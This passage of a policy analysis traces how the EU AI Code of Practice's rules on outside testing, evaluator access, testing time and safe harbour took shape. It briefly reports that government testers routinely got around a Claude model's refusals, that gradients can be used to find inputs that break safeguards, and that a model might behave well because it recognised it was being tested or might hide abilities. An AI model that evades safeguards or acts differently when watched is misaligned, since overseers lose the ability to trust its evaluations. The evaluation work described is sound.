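Companies did not get everything they wanted either. Some in industry wanted the Code to encourage outside assessment rather than require it, and only when a model posed additional risks, the company lacked expertise, and a qualified assessor was available. Tech industry bodies still called the external assessments in the third draft "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The drafters kept outside testing compulsory for new, more capable models, but with exemptions that address several of the companies' practical objections.

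This bargaining explains the final form of Appendix 3.5 better than the institutes' practice does. The institutes did not need rules about public calls, failed searches or similar models, because they tested only the models that companies agreed to share with them. The drafters had to decide when a company could refuse or do without a test. In their notes, they attribute the main changes to stakeholders' comments and credit none to an institute. CSIS reports that the AI Office invited other countries' safety institutes to the plenary as observers, so some of the unnamed comments could have come from them. But companies and civil society groups had obvious reasons to make most of the demands in the notes.

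### How the institutes tested models before release

The institutes' tests depended on voluntary agreements with companies. The US institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered access to new models and joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, according to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). The UK institute had already tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

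The two institutes then tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet together. The tests covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and they helped each other improve their methods and interpret the results. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024.

According to their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first tried the model on practice tasks, read through the results and fixed problems with their prompts or software before running the full tests. In many of these tests, the model worked as an agent, taking a series of steps on its own. Depending on the task, it could run commands, write Python programs or take other software apart.

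For comparison, the institutes also tested the earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They had adapted their agent software mainly to the Claude models. This made them less likely to miss a dangerous improvement in the new model, but it could also have made the OpenAI models look weaker than they were.

The UK and US institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in a similar way, but without the safeguard tests. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that the version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The institutes adjusted their prompts and helped the agent recover from errors, but they thought a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher.

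The table gives results from this report and from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The best comparison model may differ from row to row, and the o1 comparison included the upgraded Claude model.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
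| UK: apprentice-level cyber challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Some of the differences are tiny. In the US cyber test, the upgraded Claude model solved 13 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. o1 solved 18, including three cryptography challenges that none of the other models had solved. In the machine learning test, the percentages measure how much the model being worked on improved, not the share of tasks solved. A score of 0% means no improvement, and 100% means as much improvement as humans had managed.

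In biology, the US institute found that the upgraded Claude model mostly scored well below human experts on multiple-choice research questions, but beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had access to specialised software. The UK institute did not publish its biology results for either model. In the safeguard tests, both institutes could routinely get around the Claude model's refusals.

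In the Claude report, the institutes warned that their test results did not indicate whether the model was safe or appropriate for release. They had tested it for a limited time and in a few areas, and expected real users to find better ways of using it and of defeating its safeguards. They had also spent much less on running the model than it would have cost to pay people to do the same tasks, so a user who spent more might get further.

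The institutes' joint reports were published too late to explain most of the drafting. The Claude report came out five days after the first draft, and the o1 report came out on 18 December, one day before the second draft, which left almost no time to use it. But the institutes' testing was public knowledge well before either report, so drafters could already have known that governments tested models before release under agreements with companies.

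### Earlier promises by the companies

Companies had promised to use outside testers before the institutes existed. In July 2023, seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, told the White House that they would test their systems internally and externally before release, partly with the help of independent experts. Those tests were to cover biology and cybersecurity, among other risks.

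The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from the Seoul summit of May 2024, are even closer to the first draft. The companies promised to assess the risks of their models before release and to consider internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators or the companies' home governments. The first draft likewise mentioned a public authority, the AI Office, alongside third-party evaluators. The drafters listed the Seoul commitments among their sources, but no institute documents.

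The Seoul text therefore explains the first draft's rule at least as well as the institutes' practice does. The governments and companies that wrote the Seoul text may have had the new institutes in mind, so the institutes could have influenced the Code indirectly. But outside testing before release was already part of the White House commitments, which are older than the institutes.

Neither set of promises explains the Code's exemptions. Both were voluntary, and "as appropriate" let the Seoul companies decide when to use outside results. The drafters had to replace that discretion with conditions a regulator could check. The Ada Lovelace Institute said in March 2025 that the Code largely drew on companies' existing practices and their voluntary international commitments. That seems right about where the rules on outside evaluation started, but the Code turned a loose promise into a much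 firmer obligation.

### What disappeared after the second draft

The second draft was closest to the institutes' way of working. It allowed for government assessors and national security information, and in their notes the drafters raised the possibility of mutual recognition, under which one government's test results could count elsewhere. They also pointed out that assessors did not have to be based in the EU.

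| Feature | The institutes' practice | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government assessors | The institutes are government bodies | Named as an option | Not named | Not named |
| National security knowledge | US security agencies helped with the o1 tests | Lack of it could trigger outside assessment | No longer a trigger | No longer a trigger |
| Results shared between governments | UK and US tested models together | Possible mutual recognition, in the notes | Not mentioned in the rule or its notes | Not mentioned in the rule |

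Of the three, national security knowledge is the most distinctive. The National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US institute evaluate o1 on cyber attacks, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped on biology. CEPA, a think tank on relations between Europe and the US, calls access to such information an important reason for governments to test models. Private evaluators usually can't offer it, so whoever drafted the clause was very probably thinking of government testers. The drafter may not have meant the institutes in particular, since the US institute itself relied on other agencies for some of the expertise.

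Naming government bodies is weaker evidence, because the Seoul commitments had already done so. Mutual recognition also differs from the joint tests, in which the UK and US institutes compared their methods and findings but each ran its own tests and neither accepted the other's results as a substitute. In November, CSIS had discussed a possible role for the institutes if their network agreed on mutual recognition, and noted that others had already suggested this. The idea was therefore circulating about a month before the second draft.

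The three features suggest that the drafters had the institutes' model in mind in December 2024. That is some evidence that the institutes influenced the second draft, but not much evidence that they influenced the final text, which contains none of the three. If the institutes had been the main source of Appendix 3.5, the most recognisable parts of their practice would probably have lasted longer than one draft.

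The drafters only partly explained why they removed these features. In the third draft, they said stakeholders were concerned about the AI Office being named as a potential evaluator, and that they had never intended to require the Office to play a role before release. These concerns may also have made the drafters less willing to name other government bodies, but they didn't say so. The national security condition may have seemed unnecessary once companies had to use outside assessors for every new risk.

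### Can a national institute still be the evaluator?

A national institute could probably still qualify. The final text does not exclude government bodies or require evaluators to be in the EU. The UK and US institutes are funded by governments, not by the companies they test, and have experience protecting unreleased models and confidential information. They are parts of government departments rather than separate companies, but this is unlikely to matter because a government can enter into an agreement. A company's rival might object that a government that relies heavily on the company's models is not fully independent of it. The glossary bars "operational" dependence on the company but does not specify whether being an ordinary customer counts.

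It is less clear that an institute's usual test would be enough. Outside evaluators must meet the rules of Appendix 3 for the risk in question. The joint tests of 2024 covered cyber attacks and biology, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or harmful manipulation. The tests of AI development skills are relevant to loss of control, but they did not examine, for example, whether a model would resist being shut down. A company that used only tests like these would still need other evaluators for some of the risks it must assess.

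The institutes also warn that their tests are limited in time and scope, so a test that is useful to a government may not meet Appendix 3's standards for elicitation and reproducibility. The UK institute wrote 32 of its 47 cyber challenges itself and kept them private, which helps prevent companies from training on them but makes reproducibility harder to show. The Code lets testers show reproducibility by giving their methods to the AI Office securely, but an institute may not want to share classified material with another government's regulator.

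The Code makes the company responsible for ensuring that a qualified evaluator tests the model, but a company cannot order a foreign government to do it. An institute can turn down a request, test only for cyber risks, or stop when its priorities change. A company would be wise to arrange a private evaluator as well, or at least to ask the institute early enough to find a replacement. If it waited for the institute and then declared that nobody was available, it would not have made the early search that the exemption requires.

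### Who has tested signatories' models since 2025

Several signatories still share models with the UK institute before release. By 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to CEPA, and had evaluated more than 30 advanced models. When Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release, the UK institute was the only non-American body with access to judge its safety, so the AI Office had no access at the time. The institute published an evaluation within a week, warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

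OpenAI released GPT-5, an earlier example, on 7 August 2025, five days after the Act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply. CEPA reports that the UK institute had found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. This supports outside testing better than most of the scores from 2024 do, because the test led directly to changes in the product.

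These tests could help a company comply with Appendix 3.5, but they don't show that any company has used them for that purpose. The companies had worked with the institutes before the Code existed and would have had reasons to continue without it. Companies also use private and non-profit evaluators. CEPA mentions METR, which specialises in testing whether models can act and copy themselves autonomously, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour. Either could complement an institute's work on biology or cyber attacks.

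The AI Office can check the Model Reports to see which tests companies count towards the rule, but the public gets summaries at most. Public accounts of the AI Office's meetings with signatories are a poor substitute. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a meeting on 17 July 2026 at which the AI Office discussed how information about models' real-world use could complement evaluations before release. Such information is useful for monitoring a model after release, but it doesn't settle whether an institute's test satisfies Appendix 3.5.

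### How the Commission gets its own evaluations

The AI Office also needs tests by evaluators that companies have not chosen. To get them, it launched a €9.08 million tender for outside contractors, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported. The contractors would help it monitor whether companies comply with the Act and assess the risks of their models. Five of the tender's six lots each cover one kind of risk: the four specified in the Code, and sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI.

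These tests are separate from the ones in Appendix 3.5, so a company must arrange outside evaluators itself even if the AI Office later has its own contractors test the same model. The average of about €1.5 million per lot is modest for work that includes studying how harm might occur and building tests for it. The contractors may be able to check a company's most important claims, but they are unlikely to repeat all of its evaluations.

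The winning bidders include private and non-profit groups. The AI safety organisation FAR.AI leads the consortium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it will provide threat models, benchmarks and assessments of advanced AI models. The consultancy Technopolis won the work on sociotechnical risks and will develop risk models and evaluations with several partners, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*.

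SecureBio (2026), a biological-threat specialist in the FAR.AI consortium, announced in February 2026 that it would develop biological evaluations for the AI Office and that it had earlier won a similar contract from CAISI, the US institute. If European and American tests for biological risk become similar, this may be because the two governments hired the same supplier.

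## What evaluators are given: model access, information and time

An outside evaluator who has only an ordinary user's access, and gets it three days before release, is unlikely to find much. Appendix 3.4 of the Code therefore covers the access, information, time and resources that testers need before release. Measure 3.5 covers outsiders' access to models already on the market and protects those outsiders from retaliation.

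The rules on access and the protection from retaliation probably have different origins. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) had already listed much of the access described in Appendix 3.4, but the government had collected those ideas from companies and researchers. The protection from retaliation more likely came from academics and the computer security field.

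### What each kind of access reveals

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. With black-box access, testers send the model prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access adds a full one.

| What testers get | Level | What it can show them |
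|---|---|---|
| Answers to prompts | Black-box | Obvious weaknesses and some dangerous abilities |
| The model's written reasoning | Black-box | Whether a poor answer is a refusal or a real limit |
| A helpful-only version | Black-box | What users could do if they got past the refusals |
| Output probabilities | Grey-box | How likely an answer is, even if it rarely appears |
| Fine-tuning on their own data | Grey-box | Hidden abilities that a little training brings out |
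| Full activations and gradients | White-box | Weaknesses and hidden behaviour that prompts miss |

Helpful-only versions count as black-box access because testers still see only the answers. Output probabilities tell them more. A model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that a dangerous answer is four tokens long, and that the model has a 10% chance of choosing each token after the ones before it. The chance of the whole answer is

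0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. If a million users asked the same question, about 100 of them would get the dangerous answer. A tester with black-box access would need about

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. With the probabilities, the tester could calculate the risk from a single pass through the answer. But this works only for answers the tester has thought of, and a model can give the same help in many different words.

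Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can train simple detectors on them, such as ones that look for signs that the model is lying. Gradients measure how a tiny change to the input or the model would change the output. Testers can use them to search systematically for an input that breaks a safeguard, whereas with black-box access they mostly have to guess.

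Deeper access also carries risks for the company. Outsiders can sometimes work out a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities, and a leaked list of weaknesses would help attackers. One remedy is structured access, in which testers work through a controlled interface while the model stays on the company's servers. Charnock and colleagues think such measures, together with legal agreements and ordinary security rules, can probably control most of the risk. They concede that some newer privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for reliable use at scale.

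### What Appendix 3.4 requires before release

Appendix 3.4 applies to the company's own testers as well as to outsiders. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the final text lists what they must get:

- **Access** that is adequate for the evaluation. As appropriate, this includes activations, gradients, logits (the raw scores behind the output probabilities), written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards.
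- **Information**, such as the model's specification and system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results.
- **Time** to design or adapt the tests, fix them, run them and analyse the results. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Resources**, including enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough staff and engineering support.

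Test results can be hard to interpret without this information. A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, may include an instruction to avoid a subject. A tester who hasn't seen the prompt could wrongly conclude that the model lacks knowledge of that subject. Evaluators can also use training data to check whether the model has already seen the test questions, and earlier results to find what the company forgot to test.

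The appendix also suggests qualifications for team members: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published or widely used evaluation method, or three years of work in the field. A company may rely on an outside evaluator's assurances about its staffing instead of auditing it.

The phrase "as appropriate" is open to interpretation. According to Charnock and colleagues, a process can be appropriate under the Code if it is best practice, state of the art or more innovative than either, and they match a level of access to each. Black-box access with minimal information would be best practice and might suit a minor update. Grey-box access would be state of the art, for a model with a significant jump in abilities. White-box access would be the innovative option, for instance when the release decision depends on the evaluation.

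This is a sensible way to fill the gap, but its lowest level would rarely apply before release. Many minor updates are exempt from outside testing, and for the rest, Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art. On this reading, a company with a new and much more capable model would struggle to justify giving its evaluators only black-box access.

### What Measure 3.5 requires after release

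Once a model is on the market, the company must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to it. They get the most capable version for the risk in question, its written reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company can provide access through an online interface, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by letting anyone download the model. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, which can be stricter for the version with the fewest safeguards. Similarly safe models are exempt from this requirement too.

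The company may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce risk. It may not train its models on the evaluators' prompts or the answers to them without express permission. A stricter rule applies before release. Under Appendix 3.5, the company may not store or analyse the test data without permission if doing so would undermine the evaluation.

Measure 3.5 also bars "legal or technical retaliation" for testing a model or publishing the findings. This would cover lawsuits and blocked accounts, for example. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication until at most 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. The delay can be longer only if exceptionally necessary, for example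 because publication would materially increase the risk. A jailbreak that the company could not fix in six weeks might qualify.

The protection covers "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those the company has accepted. A university researcher who finds a dangerous flaw through an ordinary paid account may have no protection under this measure. This is a gap because researchers without a special arrangement are the most exposed. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) reports that developers may suspend the accounts of people who test their models, and that few have an adequate appeals process. It also warns that companies' existing promises to researchers may not remove enough of the legal risk.

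### How both rules changed between drafts

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access before release | "Enough" | Companies work towards grey- and white-box access | Grey- and white-box access where necessary | Activations, gradients and logits, as appropriate |
| Time before release | "Enough" | "Enough" | 20 business days as an example | 20 business days as an example |
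| Access after release | "Sufficient" | "Non-restrictive", within 30 days of a request | Free credits for approved research | Free access for an adequate number of evaluators |
| Wait before publication | Not specified | 60 days | At most 30 days | At most 30 business days, with exceptions |

In the European Commission's first draft, the drafters asked how the depth of access and the testing time should vary with the risk. They didn't answer this in the second draft, which used the terms "grey-box" and "white-box" without defining them. Under that draft, companies would have weighed the benefits against the security risks, and then only worked towards giving more evaluators such access.

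The second draft was more ambitious about access after release. The European Commission's text called for a "safe harbour regime", a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. The suggested performance indicators included giving researchers access within 30 days of a formal request and letting them publish after 60 days' notice. The drafters noted that few respondents had objected to the first version of this measure.

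*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that the draft Code went far beyond current norms. It said that companies gave selected assessors access under strict guidelines, and that the Code should also accept approaches such as bug bounties, which don't depend on "non-restrictive" access. It also objected to the time, engineering support and computing budgets that companies would have to provide.

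The drafters conceded some of these points. In the third draft, which Digital Watch reproduces, they said that access through an online interface was enough and that companies could set stricter criteria for more sensitive models. They also dropped the 30-day access target, along with all the other performance indicators. Under the final text, a company could therefore take months to decide on an application without missing any deadline in the Code.

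The time researchers must wait before publishing fell from 60 days in the second draft to 30 days in the third, then rose to 30 business days, or six weeks, in the final code.

In the third draft, the drafters responded to complaints that they had not explained what sufficient access and time meant for testing before release. They defined white-box access as constant access to a model's full weights, activations and other technical details. They also listed fine-tuning, logits, high query limits, and tools such as a web browser. But companies would provide only the lowest level of access that allowed a rigorous evaluation.

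The final text drops the labels and the lowest-level rule and mentions gradients for the first time, which makes it slightly more favourable to evaluators. It no longer lists fine-tuning as a form of access, although the rule on elicitation still gives it as an example of a testing technique.

Evaluators also lost two useful protections during drafting. The third draft tied testing time partly to whether the model was stable, meaning that its scores and main functions had stopped changing between versions. Without that condition, a company could give evaluators 20 business days with an early version and then release a noticeably better one. The third draft dropped the other protection. Under the second draft, evaluators who tested a model before release could report their results independently and were protected from retaliation, including loss of access. Appendix 3.5 contains neither guarantee.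 These evaluators may need the protection most, because they depend on the company to invite them back.

### The UK government's list of October 2023

The UK government published its list on 27 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit and the launch of the UK institute. The list's advice on outside evaluators is an early government precedent for much of Appendix 3.4.

| UK government, October 2023 | Closest match in the Code |
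|---|---|
| Enough time, and more for riskier or more complex models | Time that suits the risk and the method, with 20 business days as an example |
| Secure fine-tuning | Listed as access in the third draft only |
| Versions without safety mitigations | In the second draft and all later versions |
| Model families and internal metrics | Past evaluation results, but not model families |
| All components of a deployed system, where possible | Access to models "as part of systems", in the second draft |
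| Freedom to share results, with some restrictions | Before release in the second draft; after release in the final text |

The match is closest for model versions without safeguards. The government wanted evaluators to see what could happen if users got around the safeguards, or if someone leaked or stole the model. The Code requires access to such versions before and after release. But nothing in Appendix 3.4 corresponds to model families, groups of models that differ in only one or two respects, such as size. Testing a whole family would help evaluators predict what the next, larger model could do.

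The list is weak evidence of transfer, though, because the government did not present these ideas as its own. It described the document as a snapshot of practices that some companies already followed and others that academics and civil society were considering, and it stressed that none of this was government policy. Helpful-only access was therefore already a familiar idea in the field before the UK institute existed. The document may have made the idea better known, and a drafter could easily have used it as a checklist, but could also have found the same ideas elsewhere without reading it.

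The institutes' later work also supports the Code's rules on access and time. The UK institute's October 2024 advice on fine-tuning implies a need for access, since an outside tester can't fine-tune a closed model unless the company allows it. The joint test reports include warnings about limited time. However, most serious evaluators would have made both points.

### The academic case for deeper access

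Researchers had argued for more than black-box access before drafting of the code began. In 2023 Bucknall and Trager wrote about structured access for outside researchers, building on an idea Toby Shevlane put forward in 2022. In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, repeat the main reasons why black-box testing is limited. There are far too many possible prompts for testers to cover, so the result depends heavily on which ones they try. Black-box methods have also been unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. A company can fairly reply that most attackers who misuse a model through its website have only black-box access too. But that reply doesn't cover cases where someone steals the model or the model hides its abilities during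 tests.

The second draft's language is closer to this research than to the UK government's list, which doesn't divide evaluators' access into grey-box and white-box levels. The final text's references to activations and gradients also fit the research, since Charnock and colleagues, following Casper, use both to define white-box access. But the terms "grey-box" and "white-box" are also common in software testing, and the third draft's definitions are too loose to suggest that they were copied from a particular source.

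A drafter who looked into evaluator access in late 2024 would probably have come across the work of Casper and colleagues or of Bucknall and Trager. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) cites both for the point that evaluators need sufficient access. Shared expertise is therefore the best explanation for the rules on access before release, and researchers are the more likely source for grey- and white-box access. The UK government's list is just as plausible a source for helpful-only versions.

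### Where the 20 business days came from

The figure of 20 business days first appeared in the Code's third draft, in March 2025. The drafters called it "concrete guidance" on what enough time means, but they did not explain why they had chosen it or credit anyone. It can't have come from the UK government's list, in which the government asks for sufficient time without giving a number.

It probably wasn't a description of normal practice either. The published testing periods from 2025 are all shorter:

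| Model | Time for outside evaluators | In business days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | About one week | About 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Less than a week for the UK institute and Apollo Research | Fewer than 5 |
| GPT-5 | More than two weeks and up to three, for the evaluator with the longest access | 11 to 15 |

The figures for the Claude models come from Charnock and colleagues, and those for GPT-5 from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). These tests took place after the third draft, so the drafters could not have used them. But it would be odd for these later tests to be so much shorter if companies were already giving outsiders four weeks in early 2025.

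The drafters, or someone who commented on the second draft, most likely chose a round number. Many stakeholders had asked what sufficient time meant, and four working weeks is an obvious answer. The drafters later used the same figure for the public call for evaluators. An institute could have suggested it in an unpublished comment, but so could a company, a private evaluator or a think tank, and the number is too ordinary to identify who did.

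### Where the safe harbour came from

The safe harbour has a clearer academic precedent. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer researchers a legal and technical safe harbour to protect them from lawsuits and account suspensions. The code's first draft mentioned "assurances of non-retaliation" and included a question about when research safe harbours would be appropriate. The third draft called for a "legal and technical safe harbour regime". The matching phrase is short, but the combination of legal and technical protection is fairly specific, and the proposal was available months before the first draft.

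The institutes had much less reason to ask for such a rule. They tested models by agreement with the companies, which were unlikely to sue a government body or close its account. Independent researchers faced both risks. Mozilla had described the problem in October 2024, shortly before the first draft, so the subject was topical at the time.

Computer security is the other likely source. Companies have long promised not to take action against people who report software flaws responsibly, often on conditions much like those in Measure 3.5, such as not disrupting the service, not misusing users' data, and giving the company time to fix the flaw. In the first draft, the drafters mentioned research safe harbours and vulnerability reporting in the same question. The UK government had also recommended clear procedures for reporting vulnerabilities and compared them to bug bounties. Its document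 could have encouraged the drafters to borrow from computer security, but the practice it recommended was already established in that field.

The case for the institutes' influence is therefore weaker here than it is for access before release. Academic work and security practice explain why the rule exists. Some of its limits, such as the choice of evaluators, are explained by companies' objections. The drafters did not explain why they changed the notice period from 60 days to 30 and then to 30 business days.

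### Disputes over short and shallow access

Charnock and colleagues argue that outside evaluators still get too little time. With three weeks or less, they usually have to rely on existing tests and can't build new ones or repeat failed ones. They may find obvious problems but can't say with much confidence that a dangerous ability is absent.

Evaluators' access to a model can also be limited even when their time isn't especially short. For GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute reports that the most access any listed outside evaluator had was to a helpful-only or base model without filters. A base model has not yet had the training that teaches it to refuse. This is far more access than an ordinary user gets, but it still counts as black-box under Charnock and colleagues' scheme. The assessors also worked with early versions of the model, a situation that the third draft's stability condition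 was meant to address.

The information evaluators receive can be just as limited. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. Outsiders can't check a yes-or-no statement like this, although it is reassuring. Apollo Research had a related problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that it might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full internal reports and transcripts could help evaluators work out whether this was the reason.

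Tests can be useful even with limited access. The UK institute's work on GPT-5, for example, led OpenAI to fix vulnerabilities before release. Longer tests also take up company staff time and can delay a launch. A company that releases a major model every three months has about 65 business days between releases, so 20 days of outside testing would use nearly a third of them. If the company keeps improving the model during testing, the results may be out of date before the launch.

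The short periods do not prove that any company broke the Code. The Code gives 20 business days only as an example, and the AI Office could not enforce these rules until August 2026. Anthropic might also have argued that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was similarly safe to an earlier model and so needed no outside evaluation. Still, a company can meet the requirement to use outside evaluators while giving them much less time than the Code suggests they need.

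*Ensuring mutual privacy* argues that effective evaluation of closed models depends on privacy for both companies and evaluators. The Code provides some protection by requiring evaluators to protect confidential information and limiting what companies may do with test data. But it relies mainly on promises, and an evaluator who sends secret test questions to a company's server cannot easily check that the company has kept its promise.

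RUSI, a British security think tank, brought together about 40 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, cybersecurity and policy institutions. They discussed what "sufficient and appropriate access" should mean and began work on a common framework. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* found that there was still no shared working definition. Without one, a company and its evaluator have to negotiate access for each test, and the company controls both the model and the release date.

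## The people, meetings and company policies behind both sets of methods

Specialists were already discussing many of the Code's testing ideas in 2023, before the institutes had published anything. Some of them later built the institutes, others drafted the Code, and two people did both. Their careers suggest that the drafters knew the UK institute's methods, but also make it hard to tell whether those methods started there.

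### The drafters' earlier work

Alexander Zacherl's background is the most relevant because he was a vice-chair of Working Group 2, which was responsible for the evaluation rules. According to the Commission's biographies, which IEU Monitoring reprints, he helped build the UK institute's technical research and autonomous systems evaluations teams "at the inception" of the institute. He had previously worked at DeepMind on simulations for AI research. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the safety organisation FAR.AI, also says he was at the institute "very early on".

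Neither source gives dates for Zacherl's time at the institute, but he probably worked there for less than a year, since it opened in November 2023 and the Commission was calling him an independent systems designer by 30 September 2024. He had apparently left before the institute published its *Early lessons* in October 2024, but staff could easily have discussed the same ideas while he was there. He could therefore have brought the institute's ideas to the code, even though some of its documents came out too late to be sources.

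Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair of Working Group 3, co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute while advising the technology secretary. He announced on 5 August 2024 that he had left the civil service after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). The AI Office had published its call for participants six days earlier, and the Commission presented him as a vice-chair eight weeks later.

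Rajkumar had worked on policy, and his group dealt with safeguards and security, so the institute is less likely to have influenced the testing rules through him. But he was also a leading figure behind the Bletchley summit, so he very probably knew the list of safety practices that the UK government published for it. He can't have brought the institute's safeguard principles with him in finished form, since they came out six months after he left.

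| Drafter | Group | Link with the UK government or institute | Other relevant work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias Samwald | 2 | None mentioned | AI for science and medicine |
| Marta Ziosi | 2 | None mentioned | Standards for advanced AI, at Oxford |
| Alexander Zacherl | 2 | Helped build two of the institute's teams | DeepMind |
| Yoshua Bengio | 3 | Chaired a report whose secretariat was at the institute | Deep learning research |
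| Daniel Privitera | 3 | Lead writer of the same report | Runs the KIRA Center, a policy non-profit in Berlin |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | 3 | Co-founded the institute | AI research at Mila and Cambridge |
| Marietje Schaake | 4 | None mentioned | United Nations advisory body on AI |
| Markus Anderljung | 4 | Secondment to the UK Cabinet Office | Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Anka Reuel | 4 | None mentioned | Technical AI governance at Stanford, including *BetterBench* |

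None of the Commission's biographies mentions work for the US institute.

Bengio and Privitera were linked to the UK institute in a different way, through a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Bengio chaired the report, Privitera was its lead writer, and the institute hosted its secretariat. The institute announced the report's principles in February 2024, according to *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024). About 75 experts contributed, and 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations supported the work. The interim version came out in May 2024 and the full one in January 2025, between the Code's second and third drafts.

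Both men were therefore working with people at the institute while drafting the Code. This is a closer link than a former job, and it lasted longer than a meeting. But the report summarises research for governments and does not include instructions for companies on how to test a model. The drafters cited the interim version in their second draft only to explain which risks they had selected.

In the same explanation, the drafters cited a document from the UN advisory body on which Schaake sat. They were therefore willing to credit groups they belonged to, but they did not credit the UK institute in the evaluation measures, although two of them had helped build it. This is only slight evidence against deliberate borrowing, because Working Group 2 also did not credit the RAND paper, whose definitions it almost certainly used.

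### Papers from before the drafting

The best evidence for a common source is *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and 20 co-authors. They argued that developers should test whether models have dangerous capabilities and are inclined to use them, and should use the results in decisions about training and release. They also wanted outside researchers to have access to models and independent auditors to evaluate them. The Code covers all of these points.

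Two of the paper's co-authors, Bengio and Anderljung, later helped to draft the Code. Two others joined the institutes, Jade Leung as chief technology officer in the UK and Paul Christiano as head of AI safety in the US. The Code and the institutes could therefore each have got an idea from the paper through these co-authors, without the Code taking it from an institute. The paper came out six months before the UK government launched its institute, so it can't be a product of the institute's work.

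The paper accounts for the Code's topics much better than for its details. It makes the general case for dangerous-capability tests but does not contain the Code's figure of 20 business days or its definitions of rigour. Provisions this specific need another source, even if every drafter had read the paper.

Leung and Anderljung also both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Leung co-founded the centre at Oxford and then worked on governance at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to Data Centre Review's *Former OpenAI executive Jade Leung named as Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). Anderljung was once the centre's deputy director. The apparent connection between an institute and a drafter may therefore be a connection through this research centre. Leung's move from a leading AI company to the institute that tested that company's models also shows how hard it is to separate institute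 methods from company methods.

A second paper, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, came out in July 2024, shortly before the drafting began. Three of the nine drafters worked on it. Reuel was its first author, Anderljung was a co-author, and Nitarshan Rajkumar's profile page at Mila, the Montreal institute where he had been a researcher, lists it among his publications. Their co-authors included Lisa Soder, who later called for outside assessments by default, and Benjamin Bucknall, Stephen Casper and Robert Trager, whose work on access to models is a likely source of the Code's terms "grey-box" and "white-box".

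So at least three drafters knew the researchers who had made the academic case for deeper access, and would not have needed an institute to tell them about it. But all three were in Working Groups 3 and 4, and the paper doesn't show whether they passed the idea to colleagues in Working Group 2.

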